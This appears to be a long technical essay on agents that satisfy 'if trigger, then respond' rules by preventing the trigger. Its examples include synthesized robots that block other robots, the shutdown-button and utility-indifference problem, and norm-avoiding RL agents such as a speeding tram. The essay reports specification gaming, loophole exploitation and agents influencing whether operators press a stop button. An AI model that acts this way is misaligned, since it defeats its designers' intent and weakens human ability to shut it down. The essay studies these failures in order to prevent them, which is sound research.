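|---|---|---|---|
| broken | broken | 1 | 0 |
| broken | kept | 0 | 0.25 |
| kept | broken | 1 | 0.75 |
| kept | kept | 1 | 1 |

The standard column is the truth table of the implication. The cooperative column reverses the order of the first two rows, so a system that is going to fail should at least let the others do their work. The paper uses the numbers only to show an order of preference. The cooperative order suits assumptions that somebody wants kept, but it would be wrong for the burglar.

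One way to pursue the cooperative ranking is assume-guarantee synthesis, which Krishnendu Chatterjee and Thomas Henzinger introduced in 2007. The software builds both components together, and the pair must meet both specifications. Each component must also meet its own specification when paired with any replacement that meets the original partner's specification. For example, suppose one component sends signals at times of its own choosing and a second must repeat each signal one step later. If the first signals every third step, the second could repeat the signals on a timer without detecting them. Assume-guarantee synthesis rules out the timer and requires a component that detects the signals, because the timer would fail with a partner that signals every second step.

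The requirement for replacement partners is still an implication, though. A component could meet it by making the new partner fail.

### A robot that blocks another robot

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) shows a synthesis tool doing what the coach did. Two robots share a maze of six cells. Walls separate the upper and lower cells on the left and right, so the robots can move between rows only through the middle.

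| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Upper row** | our robot's goal | passage | other robot's goal |
| **Lower row** | other robot's goal | passage | our robot's goal |

Two robots start in the lower corners, and each can move one cell per turn into an empty cell. Our robot must visit both of its goals infinitely often. It can't guarantee this if the other robot can park in the passage forever, so the designer adds the assumption that the other robot also visits both of its own goals infinitely often.

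With a good controller, our robot waits until the other robot has gone up through the passage, then moves into the lower middle cell. When the other robot reaches its upper goal, ours goes up and turns left to its own goal. Both robots can then come down in the same way.

A synthesis tool called slugs produced a different controller. Our robot waits until the other one has gone up, then drives into the lower left corner and stays there, so the other robot can never visit its goal there again. The assumption therefore fails, and our robot no longer has to visit its own upper goal. If the other robot doesn't set off at once, ours parks in the passage instead.

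The standard algorithm blocked the other robot in all five sizes of maze that Majumdar and colleagues tried. These are three of them, with results from their own algorithm for comparison:

| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 second | 46 states, under 1 second |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 seconds | 5,799 states, 201 seconds |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 second | 14,259 states, 32 seconds |

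Blocking needs a much smaller controller than taking turns. When the researchers let the other robot jump over our robot and move two cells per turn, our robot could no longer stop it from reaching its goals. The standard algorithm then built controllers that worked as intended, and the one for the 3 × 20 maze had 3,926 states. The unavoidable ceiling leak had the same effect on the cleaning robot.

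### Leaving the other party a way to succeed

As a remedy, Majumdar and colleagues propose an extra requirement called non-conflictingness. At every point the controller can reach, the environment must still have some way to continue that meets its assumptions, even if it doesn't take it. In the maze, our robot may wait in the passage for a while, but it may not permanently block the other robot from reaching a goal.

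No condition on single traces can express this requirement. A controller satisfies such a condition if all its traces do, so a controller that produces only some of those traces also satisfies it. But the traces left out may be the only ones in which the other party reaches its goal. Majumdar and colleagues give an example with a loop of three states and an exit that leads to the environment's goal. The environment can always reach its goal through the exit. Removing the exit leaves only the endless loop, which was already one of the original controller's traces.

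A service desk log with no reports could likewise come from a desk that would have answered every call or from one that would have answered none. The designer has now said that customers should be able to report faults, which removes the earlier doubt about intent. But the log still can't show whether the desk meets that requirement, because it records only what customers did and the requirement is about what they could have done.

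Synthesis software can check the requirement because it has a graph of every move open to both sides. The standard algorithm grows and shrinks sets of states in three nested loops until the sets stop changing. The new algorithm adds a fourth loop to separate states where the system can reach its own goal from states where it can only keep the environment from reaching its goal. In theory, the extra loop barely affects the worst case. The number of steps grows as the square of the number of states with either three or four loops, because the exponent is half the number of loops, rounded up. But in the mazes that our robot could block, the new algorithm took about ten times as long as the standard one.

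The requirement also assumes that the other party can use whatever route remains open, a limitation the researchers point out. Suppose the other robot has gone up through the passage but must return to the lower left to recharge before it goes on to the upper right. Our robot is now in the lower middle cell, waiting for it to reach the upper right. The other robot still has a way to succeed in theory, but in practice the two robots wait for each other.

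### Best effort and its excuses

Nine years earlier, D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues (2010) had defined two standards for controllers in *Synthesis of Live Behaviour Models*. A best-effort controller may prevent the environment from keeping the assumptions only where every other correct controller would have had to as well. An assumption-preserving controller never prevents the environment from keeping them.

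The second standard is stricter. In one of the paper's examples, a controller starts by choosing between two actions. The first leads to a situation where both sides can succeed. The controller takes the second, after which it can't reach its goals while the assumptions hold, so it can remain correct only by stopping the assumptions from holding. Itqualifies as best effort because no correct controller could do better after that action, but it fails the stricter standard because it could have taken the first action instead.

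D'Ippolito and colleagues also give a test that designers can run before they build anything. They replace the guarantees with "false" and check whether any controller satisfies the resulting specification, which it could do only by making the assumptions fail. This is the substitution from the vacuity check, applied to the environment's side of the specification. If no such controller exists from any state of the environment, every correct controller is assumption-preserving.

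Their main example fails the test. A factory robot carries products between an oven, a drill and a press, on the assumption that raw products keep arriving. To keep the model finite, the researchers let each finished product return as a new raw one, so the arrivals depended on the robot's work. A correct solution could then be a robot that does "absolutely nothing", because raw products stop arriving and the robot is no longer required to finish any.

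They suggest a better assumption, which is itself a response rule: if a product reaches the out tray, it eventually comes back to the in tray. An idle robot can't make this assumption fail. If nothing reaches the out tray, the assumption holds vacuously, which helps the designer because the robot is still required to deliver its products.

### Levels of cooperation

A controller can't always give both sides everything, so *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, by Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, ranks controllers by how much they secure for each side. Their software builds a controller at the highest achievable level, and the controller moves up a level during the run if the environment's behaviour allows it. In the worst case, the computing time is doubly exponential in the length of the specification, as it is for ordinary synthesis from temporal logic.

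The paper illustrates the levels with a computer firm that has a repair contract. If a customer's computer breaks, the firm must eventually either deliver a new one, or repair the old one and bring free printing supplies. The contract assumes that any traffic blockade on the way eventually clears, but the firm can itself block the road.

| What the firm does | Does it keep its promise? | Can the assumptions still hold? |
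|---|---|---|
| blocks the road and does nothing else | only in the sense that the condition fails | no |
| sends a technician with supplies | yes, if the assumptions hold | yes |
| keeps delivering new computers but blocks the road | yes, always | no |
| keeps delivering new computers and leaves the road clear | yes, always | yes |

The last row is the best and the first is the worst. The two in between have no fixed order, because one is better for the guarantees and the other for the assumptions. Bloem and colleagues leave that choice to the application, so the designer still has to rank those two.

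Under the contract, the firm owes a repair only if the computer breaks and the road is clear, so it can avoid the repair by making either condition false. Nobody wants the computer to break, so the customer would welcome a firm that prevented breakdowns. But a firm that blocked the road would be taking away something that belongs to the customer and everyone else who drives on it.

The environment can also be a person. The same paper describes a flight system that adds small forces to the pilot's own. Its specification requires a smooth result if the pilot steers reasonably, which the system could satisfy by adding forces that make the pilot steer badly.

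Later work still requires controllers to leave the environment some freedom to act. For example, *Most General Winning Secure Equilibria Synthesis in Graph Games* (2024) applies this requirement to several systems that share one environment.

### Assuming only what the environment can deliver

Another approach is to be stricter about what counts as an assumption. *Proper Linear-time Specifications of Environment Behaviors in Nondeterministic Planning and Reactive Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) defines an assumption as a set of one or more strategies that the environment might be following. A strategy here is a rule that picks the environment's next move based on what has happened so far.

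Their example is an agent that must drive a car to another city, on the assumption that the car doesn't crash. If that assumption is read as a condition on traces, the agent can satisfy the specification by driving into a wall. But no strategy of the environment can guarantee that the car won't crash, because the agent is driving. Under the stricter definition, "no crash" is therefore not an assumption about the environment, and the designer would have to make it one of the agent's duties.

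The maze assumption fails for the same reason. The other robot can't guarantee that it will visit its goals, since ours can block it. A designer could assume instead that the other robot reaches its goals if ours keeps leaving the way clear. Our robot couldn't make that assumption false by blocking, so it would still have to make its own visits.

This removes the reward for blocking but doesn't forbid it. If our robot could reach both of its goals while shutting the other robot out, the new specification would allow it, but non-conflictingness would not.

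The definition also rules out some vacuous traces. For example, as a condition on traces, the assumption "if an inspector ever comes, the records are complete for every day" allows an empty record book in a year without an inspection. But a clerk who can't see the future can guarantee the rule only by filling in the book every day, so the definition excludes that trace. In an ordinary response rule, the response comes after the trigger. A clerk can guarantee "if a request comes, eventually answer it" by waiting for requests and answering them, so the definition still allows a year without requests.

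### What a learner can use

A reinforcement learning agent usually has no graph of everyone's possible moves. It learns from the runs it takes part in, so it can't calculate whether the other party could still have succeeded. Of the methods above, the payoff table is the easiest to adapt to such an agent because, if the rules have deadlines, a designer can give the payoffs as rewards at the end of each run.

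Suppose a robot shares a corridor with another machine. If the robot leaves the way open, the other machine always satisfies the assumptions made about it, and the robot meets its own guarantees with probability s. With the standard payoffs, leaving the way open earns s on average and blocking earns 1, so the robot blocks unless s = 1. With the cooperative payoffs, leaving the way open earns s + 0.25(1 − s) on average, while a robot that blocks the way and neglects its own work, as the slugs robot did, earns 0.

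But a robot that can block the corridor and still do its own work earns 0.75. When s is below two thirds, that is more than it would earn by leaving the corridor open. The size of the payoffs matters as well as their order, as it did with the warehouse owner's lost parcels. A designer who wants the corridor kept open would have to set the third payoff much lower.

An engineer can at least test the trained policy for non-conflictingness by stopping the robot at points it has reached, putting a scripted partner in the other machine's place, and seeing whether the partner can still reach its goals. One success shows that the goals are still reachable from that point. Repeated failure is weaker evidence that they aren't, because the script may be bad at the task. For the service desk, the engineer can place some calls and see whether anyone answers.

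Rewarding the service agent for each request it receives would be a poor substitute, because the agent would then gain by provoking complaints, just as it gains by discouraging them if complaints reduce its reward.

### The stop button

The difficulty is most serious when the request is an order to stop. The rule "if someone presses the stop button, shut down" has the form G(p → F d), so an agent satisfies it if nobody ever presses the button. This holds whether the agent works so well that nobody wants to stop it, as the operator hopes, or its influence keeps someone from pressing the button.

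*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists what a designer would want from an agent besides responding to the shutdown button. The agent should have no incentive to prevent or cause a press, should build other systems only if they also obey the button, and should otherwise pursue its normal goal. Thorstad (2026) doubts that the shutdown problem supports the most alarming conclusions about AI, but in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* he also lists "do not try to prevent shutdown requests" as a separate requirement. He drops the ban on causing requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage a shutdown.

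In Soares and colleagues' model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent receives its normal payoff if they don't press the button, and a separate payoff for shutting down if they do.

That second payoff is hard to set, as a made-up example shows. Suppose normal work is worth 10 points and there is a 40% chance of a press. The agent could lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but either action would reduce the value of its normal work by 1 point.

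| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Lower the chance | Raise the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 14 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

The agent gains by making a press less likely if the reward for shutting down is too low, and more likely if it is too high. Here, any reward between 7 and 10.2 gives it no reason to do either. If influencing the press reduces the agent's reward by only 0.1, the safe range shrinks to between 9.7 and about 10.02. The value of normal work also changes as the agent goes along, so a shutdown reward that starts in the safe range may later fall outside it.

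### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed making the agent indifferent to the event, and Soares and colleagues adapted the idea to their model. They add a compensation to the shutdown payoff and calculate it separately for each first action:

compensation = (expected normal payoff if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown payoff if somebody does)

The first term makes up for the work the agent loses by shutting down, and the second cancels the value of the shutdown itself. Whether or not anyone presses the button, the agent now expects the normal value of the action it chose. In the example, leaving the button alone is worth 10 and either kind of influence is worth 9. The agent won't give up even a small amount of normal work to change the chance of a press, and after a press it still does best by shutting down.

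Soares and colleagues then show where this goes wrong. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery. Making the machines stop when the button is pressed would lower the normal-work payoff from 10 to 9.99, and leaving that feature out would lower the shutdown payoff by 1,000. The compensation adds the 1,000 back, so the agent values software with the feature at 9.99 and software without it at 10. It therefore leaves the feature out, and the machines don't stop on request even though the agent itself still does.

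Another fault comes from calculating the normal payoff on the condition that nobody presses the button, which makes the agent choose its first action as if it were certain that nobody would. Suppose a coin toss will bring the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it arranges for the button to be pressed whenever the coin lands tails, then an unpressed button always means heads, and its expected payoff rises to 10, even though the coin is no more likely to land heads. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news, and it gives the agent a reason to cause presses.

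Indifference also gives the agent no reason to protect the button. If an action is worth 10.1 in normal work and happens to make a press less likely, the agent takes it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) finds a similar weakness in a simpler version, which bases the compensation on the value the agent would expect once it has reached the state with the button. If avoiding that state has a slight cost, the agent accepts shutdown, but a slight benefit could lead it to avoid shutdown. The paper suggests basing the compensation on the value the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown.

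An indifferent agent ranks outcomes the same whether or not the button is pressed, just as the owner of the chairs doesn't mind whether a chair is moved. The operator does mind, because they want the button to work when they need it.

### Neutral agents and obedient dogs

A newer method trains neutrality directly. Thorstad describes 2026 work in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where stepping on a button delays the end of the episode. The training rewards agents for making each possible episode length equally likely and for collecting as many coins as they can in whichever length occurs. The agents learned to do both nearly perfectly.

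Thorstad objects that this reduces performance too much. In his example, an episode lasts two steps, or five if the agent steps on the button. Suppose the short episode yields one coin and the long one yields two. An ordinary agent always chooses the long episode and gets two coins, while a neutral agent chooses it half the time and averages 1.5. If the long episode yielded 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one.

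An operator who wants to decide when the agent stops faces another difficulty. A neutral agent doesn't favour long episodes, but in this example it still postpones the end in half of its runs, whatever the operator would have chosen.

Thorstad suggests looking at what the agent prefers once somebody has asked it to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six conditions, an agent that expects to do better if its shutdown button isn't pressed will act to prevent the press. Thorstad replies that the theorem describes agents that nobody has yet asked to stop. A request is evidence that carrying on could be very harmful, and an agent that cares about human preferences would also care about the request for its own sake.

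This explains why an agent might respond to a request better than it explains why the agent would leave people free to make one. In Thorstad's model, the human speaks first, and the agent then decides what to do about the button. A dog that always drops things when told to, but has learned to stay out of earshot, still has the conditional preference he describes. An agent trained only to satisfy the response rule has no reason to stay within earshot. Thorstad's point about evidence does help if the agent cares about the harm, because it would then want to hear the warning.

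## Does it matter who made the trigger fail, and why?

One dog may miss its owner's call because of the wind, and another because it has learned to stay out of earshot. Neither hears the call, so neither drops anything. Most people would blame only the second dog, because it made the trigger fail and did so to escape the response. Researchers have built tests for whether an artificial agent caused such a failure and whether it did so for that purpose. The tests are useful for rules with exceptions, but they can't distinguish gaming from hazard avoidance, because a careful cleaning robot also prevents the trigger and does so because of the rule.

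### Creating an exception in order to use it

*Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "norm avoidance" for when an agent follows the letter of a rule but uses a loophole to get round its purpose. Typically, the agent brings about an exception to the rule and then does what the rule would otherwise forbid.

One example is a "vegan" version of the arcade game Pac-Man. Eating ghosts earns points, but a rule forbids it, except that Pac-Man may eat an adjacent orange ghost in self-defence. An agent trained to score points therefore gains by moving next to orange ghosts. Pac-Man has to get next to a ghost to eat it anyway, so the exception almost always allows it to eat orange ghosts.

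Another example is a self-driving tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. The tram waits at a stop to pick up more passengers, which makes it late, and then speeds to make up the time. If it had left on schedule, it would have arrived on time without speeding, but with fewer passengers.

Logicians say that an exception "defeats" a rule. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) gives the example of "birds fly", which usually holds, but learning that a bird is a penguin blocks the conclusion that it flies. We can also write a rule with an exception as a conditional. "Never speed, unless you are late" becomes "if you are on time, keep to the limit", or G(on_time → within_limit). The trigger is being on time, and the tram makes it false. Norm avoidance is therefore antecedent avoidance applied to a conditional prohibition.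 The speeding tram and the parked parcel robot are in the bottom row of the arrow's truth table, where p and d are both false.

The parcel robot's trigger is false at the start, so the robot can avoid triggering it by staying where it is, whereas the tram's trigger starts out true and the tram has to act to make it false.

### Who defeated the rule?

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis, gives a preliminary definition of norm avoidance. It keeps two facts about each step separate: whether the agent did what the rule asks, and whether the rule was in force. Speeding is non-compliance at any time, but it is a violation only while the tram is on schedule. A step is norm avoidant if the rule has been defeated, the agent doesn't comply with it, and neither of these excuses applies:

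1. Something outside the agent defeated the rule, and no route to the agent's goal complies with it.
2. The rule was defeated on a fully compliant route to one of the agent's goals, and no compliant route would have left it in force.

(As worded, the definition asks for both excuses at once, but Alcaraz's first test case excuses a car that has only the first.)

To apply the first excuse, the software has to work out who defeated the rule. For each action, the agent learns an expected value for keeping the rule in force, assuming it makes the best choices afterwards. When nothing is random, the value is 0 if the agent can still keep the rule in force to the end and −1 if it can't. The agent is responsible for the defeat if another available action had a higher value than the one it took. For the tram, leaving on time has a value of 0 and waiting has −1, so a tram that waits is responsible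 for being late. If a broken-down lorry blocks the line, every action has a value of −1, so the tram isn't responsible.

The value depends on the worst moment of a route, not on a total over all its steps. A defeated rule usually stays defeated, so a total would make a long route look worse than a short one even if the agent had nothing to do with the defeat. The software also records who was responsible, because the tram may start speeding several steps after it waited.

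This definition has no threshold, so when outcomes are random, an agent is responsible if its action made the defeat even slightly more likely. A tram that holds its doors for a passenger on crutches is therefore responsible if it then runs late. The definition also applies to only one agent at a time. Alcaraz points out that agents could cooperate by defeating each other's rules. For example, two trams could take turns holding each other up, and each could then attribute its delay to an external cause.

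### Three methods and six cases

Alcaraz proposes three training methods that rank several aims in strict order. The agent picks the actions that do best on the first aim, and uses each later aim only to choose among the actions that remain.

| Method | Aims, in order |
|---|---|
| Lex | fewest violations; least non-compliance with rules the agent itself defeated; most reward |
| Lex-C | the first two aims of Lex; most goals reached; least non-compliance of any kind; most reward |
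| Lex-O | as Lex-C, but the second aim forgives an agent that defeated the rule on a compliant route to another goal |

The thesis compares these with a policy that only maximises reward, using six small examples:

| Case | Answer counted as correct | What the reward-only policy does | Methods that get it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A car may use the pavement only if the road is blocked. It is, and there is no detour. | use the pavement | the same | none |
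| 2. As case 1, but with a detour | take the detour | uses the pavement | Lex |
| 3. A household may buy from the national grid only if it took less than its optimal amount from a shared pool. | take the optimal amount and don't buy | takes the optimal amount and buys anyway | none |
| 4. As case 3, but the household can take less in order to share with neighbours. | share, then buy | takes the optimal amount and buys anyway | Lex, Lex-C |
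| 5. A tram may speed only if it is late. | leave on time | waits, then speeds | none |
| 6. As case 5, but at a busy stop where waiting serves a second goal | wait, keep to the limit, and shorten the next stop | speeds while on time | none |

The reward-only policy is correct in one of the six cases, Lex in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. When a method ranked two routes as equal, Alcaraz reported the worse one, so lucky tie-breaking didn't raise any of these scores.

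Still, the results mostly show that the methods do what their inventor designed them to. Each example has only a few states and no randomness, and Alcaraz decided which answers were correct. The answer to case 4 is open to dispute, as the thesis acknowledges. Someone who thinks the household shouldn't benefit from an exception it created would score Lex-C at six and Lex-O at five.

The reward-only policy is also a weak comparison, because it ignores the rule. It breaks the rule in cases 3, 4 and 6, and case 5 is the only one where it uses an exception that it created. A better comparison would be an agent that first minimises violations and then maximises reward. Given how the cases are set up, such an agent should create and use the exception in cases 3, 5 and 6, which is the behaviour the three methods are meant to prevent.

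A strict order of aims causes trouble when outcomes are random. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose first aim is to avoid collisions. Any trip carries some risk of a collision, so the car stays in the garage, much as the parcel robot stays in its charging bay. Alcaraz suggests allowing a margin of tolerance at each step, but somebody then has to decide how much extra risk a trip is worth.

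Lex-O also has a gap, because it checks whether the household's route served another goal but not whether the household took it for that reason. A household that shares with its neighbours only because sharing lets it buy gets the same forgiveness as a generous one.

### Would the agent have done the same without the rule?

Alcaraz uses dog adoptions during the COVID-19 lockdowns to show why the reason matters. Adoptions rose, partly because dog owners could go out for walks when other people had to stay at home. People who adopted a dog in order to go out were using a loophole, unlike those who wanted a dog anyway. A natural test is whether the person would have adopted the dog without the lockdown.

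The test works less well for the tram. In case 5, the reward-only policy takes no account of the speed limit. It waits and then speeds, and it would do the same without the rule, so the test excuses it.

The answer is different when we ask what the tram would do if the limit also applied to late trams. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a punctual trip is worth 10 points, the extra passengers add 3, and arriving late subtracts 5. Waiting and then speeding to arrive on time earns 13. If the tram had to keep to the limit, waiting would earn only 8, so it would leave on time and get 10. The extra passengers give it a reason to wait even without the rule, but with a limit in place, it waits only because late trams are exempt.

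Alcaraz thinks the problem is easier to handle in machines than in people. People can lie about why they want a dog, and a law against adopting one to get out of the house would also affect people who sincerely want one. According to the thesis, artificial agents "cannot have insincere or instrumental intentions". They may have no reason to lie in this case, but other researchers have defined instrumental intentions for artificial agents and tested for them.

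### A formal definition of intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by what would make an alternative just as attractive. An agent that chose action a intended outcome o if some other action would have been just as good with o guaranteed:

value of a ≤ value of the other action, with o guaranteed

In their example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would be just as happy not to water them, so she intended the growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to burn down the garage, so the car's destruction is a side effect, even if he foresaw it.

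An agent can also have several reasons at once. The definition therefore looks for a set of outcomes that together make the alternative just as good, and requires that no smaller part of the set would be enough. This keeps side effects out. Applied to three imaginary dog owners during a lockdown, it works like this:

| Owner | Value of company | Value of outings | Cost of the dog | Total with the dog | Smallest guarantee that makes "no dog" as good |
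|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole user | 1 | 7 | 5 | 3 | outings (7) |
| Dog lover | 10 | 4 | 5 | 9 | company (10) |
| Mixed motives | 5 | 5 | 2 | 8 | company and outings (10) |

The loophole user intended the outings, but the dog lover didn't. The owner with mixed motives intended both the outings and the company, although company alone would have justified the cost of the dog even without a lockdown.

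For the tram, guaranteeing the extra passengers would raise the value of leaving on time to 13, as much as waiting and speeding. Guaranteeing only the right to speed would leave it at 10. By this definition, the tram intends to pick up passengers and its right to speed is a side effect. The three tests therefore disagree:

| | Same choice without the rule? | Same choice without the exception? | Was the exception intended? |
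|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole user | no | no | yes |
| Dog lover | yes | yes | no |
| Mixed motives | yes | yes | yes |
| Tram | yes | no | no |

A transport authority would probably care most about the middle column, because it shows whether the exception makes the tram late more often. The definition of intention is narrower and concerns the agent's aims.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of intention in AI. Many accounts start from an agent's beliefs, desires and plans, which are hard to identify in a trained network. The definition by Ward and colleagues is still used. For example, *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts it but applies it to an algorithm's design, asking which outcomes explain the algorithm's structure.

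### Testing for intention from behaviour

Observers can apply this definition without looking inside the agent. They guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. Ward and colleagues use earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent that had trained with coins in many places went for the coin wherever it was.

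The café owner could run a similar test by putting lids on all the cups. If the robot then drives faster, it had been driving slowly to prevent spills.

The test can mislead when the change affects more than the outcome. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make it, the model refused. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive. But the extra sentence may have revealed what the text was about, or given more weight to the model's training against causing harm.

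Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with their main definition if the agent always adapts optimally and chooses its action over the alternative only when that action is strictly better. Bacchiani's FrozenLake agents don't meet the second condition, so a change in their route may again be just tie-breaking.

Agents can also make a trigger fail through lack of skill. In one of the Pac-Man experiments by Neufeld and colleagues, the more important rule required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reached 100, and a less important one forbade eating ghosts at all. Agents trained with one of the two learning algorithms broke the first rule in 40.6% of games and ate an average of 0.093 ghosts per game. So in at least half of the games, Pac-Man complied with both rules because it ate no ghosts and never reached 100 points.

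These agents won only 18% of their games. Agents trained with the same algorithm won 93% when only the ban on eating ghosts applied and 82% when only the other rule did, so combining the rules made a difference. The agents given both rules may have learned to keep their scores down, or they may have failed to learn a good strategy and died early, and the averages fit both explanations.

### The careful robot fails the same tests

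The cleaning robot that never spills anything is responsible for the absence of spills, because it could have driven into a table and brought the rule G(spill → F cleaned) into force. Neither of Alcaraz's excuses applies. Nothing outside the robot prevented the spills, and the robot could have brought the rule into force, complied with it and still reached its goal by knocking over a drink and mopping it up.

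If we extend the definition to this rule, a careful robot that doesn't mop is norm avoidant. If mopping never fails, Lex would rank the careful robot below one that spills a drink and cleans it up, and below one that spends the day mopping a dry floor. Alcaraz designed the methods for prohibitions with exceptions and doesn't apply them to response rules. But the same extension gives the right answer for a parcel robot whose deliveries never fail, because Lex would make it pick up and deliver a parcel. If deliveries can fail, each pick-up risks a violation, so Lex would keep the robot parked.

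The test by purpose does no better, since each robot avoids its trigger because of its rule. The parcel robot with a delivery reward of 5, a 95% success rate, an effort penalty of 1 and a satisfaction bonus of 100 stays parked. Without the rule, it would have no bonus to lose and would fetch parcels, because an attempt would return 3.75 on average. The cleaning robot would have no reason to drive slowly without its own rule.

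The definition of intention gives the same result. Suppose each robot is sure to get its satisfaction bonus whatever it does. The parcel robot's return from trying would then rise to 103.75, above the 100 it gets for staying parked, and the cleaning robot could save time by driving faster. So each robot was avoiding the trigger to keep its bonus. The café owner set up the bonus hoping the robot would do that.

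A robot can also pass the test by purpose and still be useless. If a parcel robot is penalized for effort and gets no reward for deliveries, it stays parked with or without the rule. It passes because the rule isn't why it stays parked, but the warehouse owner still gets no deliveries.

### The prevention doctrine in contract law

Contracts often contain response rules, such as "if the architect certifies the repairs, the owner must pay the builder". Courts have long dealt with people who keep the "if" part from coming true. Section 245 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, excuses a condition of a party's duty if that party's breach of contract contributes materially to the condition's failure. The duty can then fall due even though the condition never occurred. Open Casebook's *Breach* reproduces the section with its official comments.

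In one of the illustrations, a builder finishes repairs worth $20,000, and the owner persuades the architect to withhold the certificate, but the owner still has to pay. In another, a man has agreed to pay his wife $100,000 if she survives him. He shoots her and then himself, and he dies a day after she does. Her estate can claim the money from his estate.

The party in breach has to show that the condition would have failed anyway, so the builder doesn't have to prove that the architect would otherwise have signed. The same rule would help the customers of the service desk that nobody could reach by phone, because they can't easily prove how many faults they would have reported.

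Besides who prevented the condition and why, it matters under the doctrine whether that party had a duty to see that the condition occurred. Under section 225 of the *Restatement*, the failure of a condition is not a breach unless the party had such a duty. Suppose an insurer gives its customers better locks solely to pay fewer theft claims. It has deliberately made the trigger for its own duty less likely, but this is not a breach, because the insurer has no duty to ensure that thefts occur.

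Section 245 therefore applies only if the party has broken a duty, either one written into the contract or one that a court supplies, such as the duty of good faith. The official comment adds that there is no breach if the other party accepted the risk or if the failure to cooperate was justifiable.

One illustration in the *Restatement* leaves the result open for this reason. A buyer pays $500,000 for a factory and promises another $100,000 if its profits pass a certain level in the first year. After six months the buyer sells the factory to someone who dismantles it. The sale led to the end of the profits, but whether the seller gets the bonus depends on whether good faith required the buyer to keep the factory running for the year. In *Thor Props., LLC v Chetrit Group LLC*, a New York court likewise said that the doctrine applies only when consistent with what the parties intended.

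English courts give a different remedy but still have to decide what the party owed. In November 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled on a case in which the buyers of second-hand tankers had, by their own breach, prevented a condition for paying their deposits from being met. Clifford Chance's *Supreme Court rules no deemed fulfilment of conditions precedent in English law* (2025) reports that the court refused to treat the condition as fulfilled. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court finds there is no principle in English law*, the judges considered doing so a fiction that tends to obscure the reasoning. The sellers couldn't claim the deposits as a debt, so they had to seek damages for the breach instead. Hausfeld's *King Crude* notes that the duty to cooperate in carrying out a contract is uncontroversial.

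A warehouse owner could copy either approach. Under the American one, the software would treat a parcel that the robot should have fetched as already picked up, so a delivery would be due. Under the English one, the owner would add a separate penalty for leaving the parcel on the shelf. Both require the owner to decide first which parcels the robot should fetch. Neither approach would penalize the careful café robot, because the café owner has no duty to anyone to let spills happen.

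## What must be known about the designer's intent, and how can it be found out?

Someone who wants to tell hazard avoidance from gaming needs to know at least three things that a response rule leaves out:

1. how the designer ranks "no trigger" against "trigger with response"
2. how much of the task's value the agent may give up to avoid the trigger
3. which means of avoidance the designer allows

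### Three hard cases

A courier firm trains a robot under the rule "if you accept a fragile parcel, eventually deliver it unbroken", and the robot learns to refuse fragile parcels. Suppose it refuses them openly at the counter, which the firm allows, and the refusals lose the firm no other business. A firm that specialises in glassware would object, because it wants fragile parcels accepted and delivered. A firm that loses money on fragile parcels even when they arrive intact would be glad that the robot refuses them. The means and side effects are the same for both firms, so only how each firm ranks refusing a fragile parcel against delivering it can distinguish the two cases.

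The café owner ranks "no spill" first but also wants the floor washed every night, for which the cleaning robot carries a bucket of water. The robot stops carrying liquids, so it never spills anything and never washes the floor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a washed floor is worth 10 to the owner, that a spill is worth −20 even after the robot mops it up, and that the robot would otherwise spill water on 2% of nights. Leaving the bucket behind avoids an average loss of 0.4 a night but gives up the 10 from a washed floor. Driving more slowly would be a good way to prevent the same spills if it reduced the night's value by only 0.2.

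In an archive, water can ruin papers before the robot reaches for its mop, so a spill might cost 1,000. Leaving the bucket behind then saves 20 a night, and the archivist should want the robot to do it. The archivist and the café owner rank the outcomes in the same order, but they differ in how much they would pay to avoid the trigger. Avoidance is worthwhile when:

lost task value < reduction in the chance of a trigger × cost of a trigger that gets its response

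Suppose a floor sensor detects spills and the rule is "if the sensor reports a spill, mop it up". The robot disconnects the sensor. The owner prefers "no report" to "report, then mopping", and disconnecting it takes no time away from the robot's other work. The owner still objects, because the floor may be wet and nobody will know.

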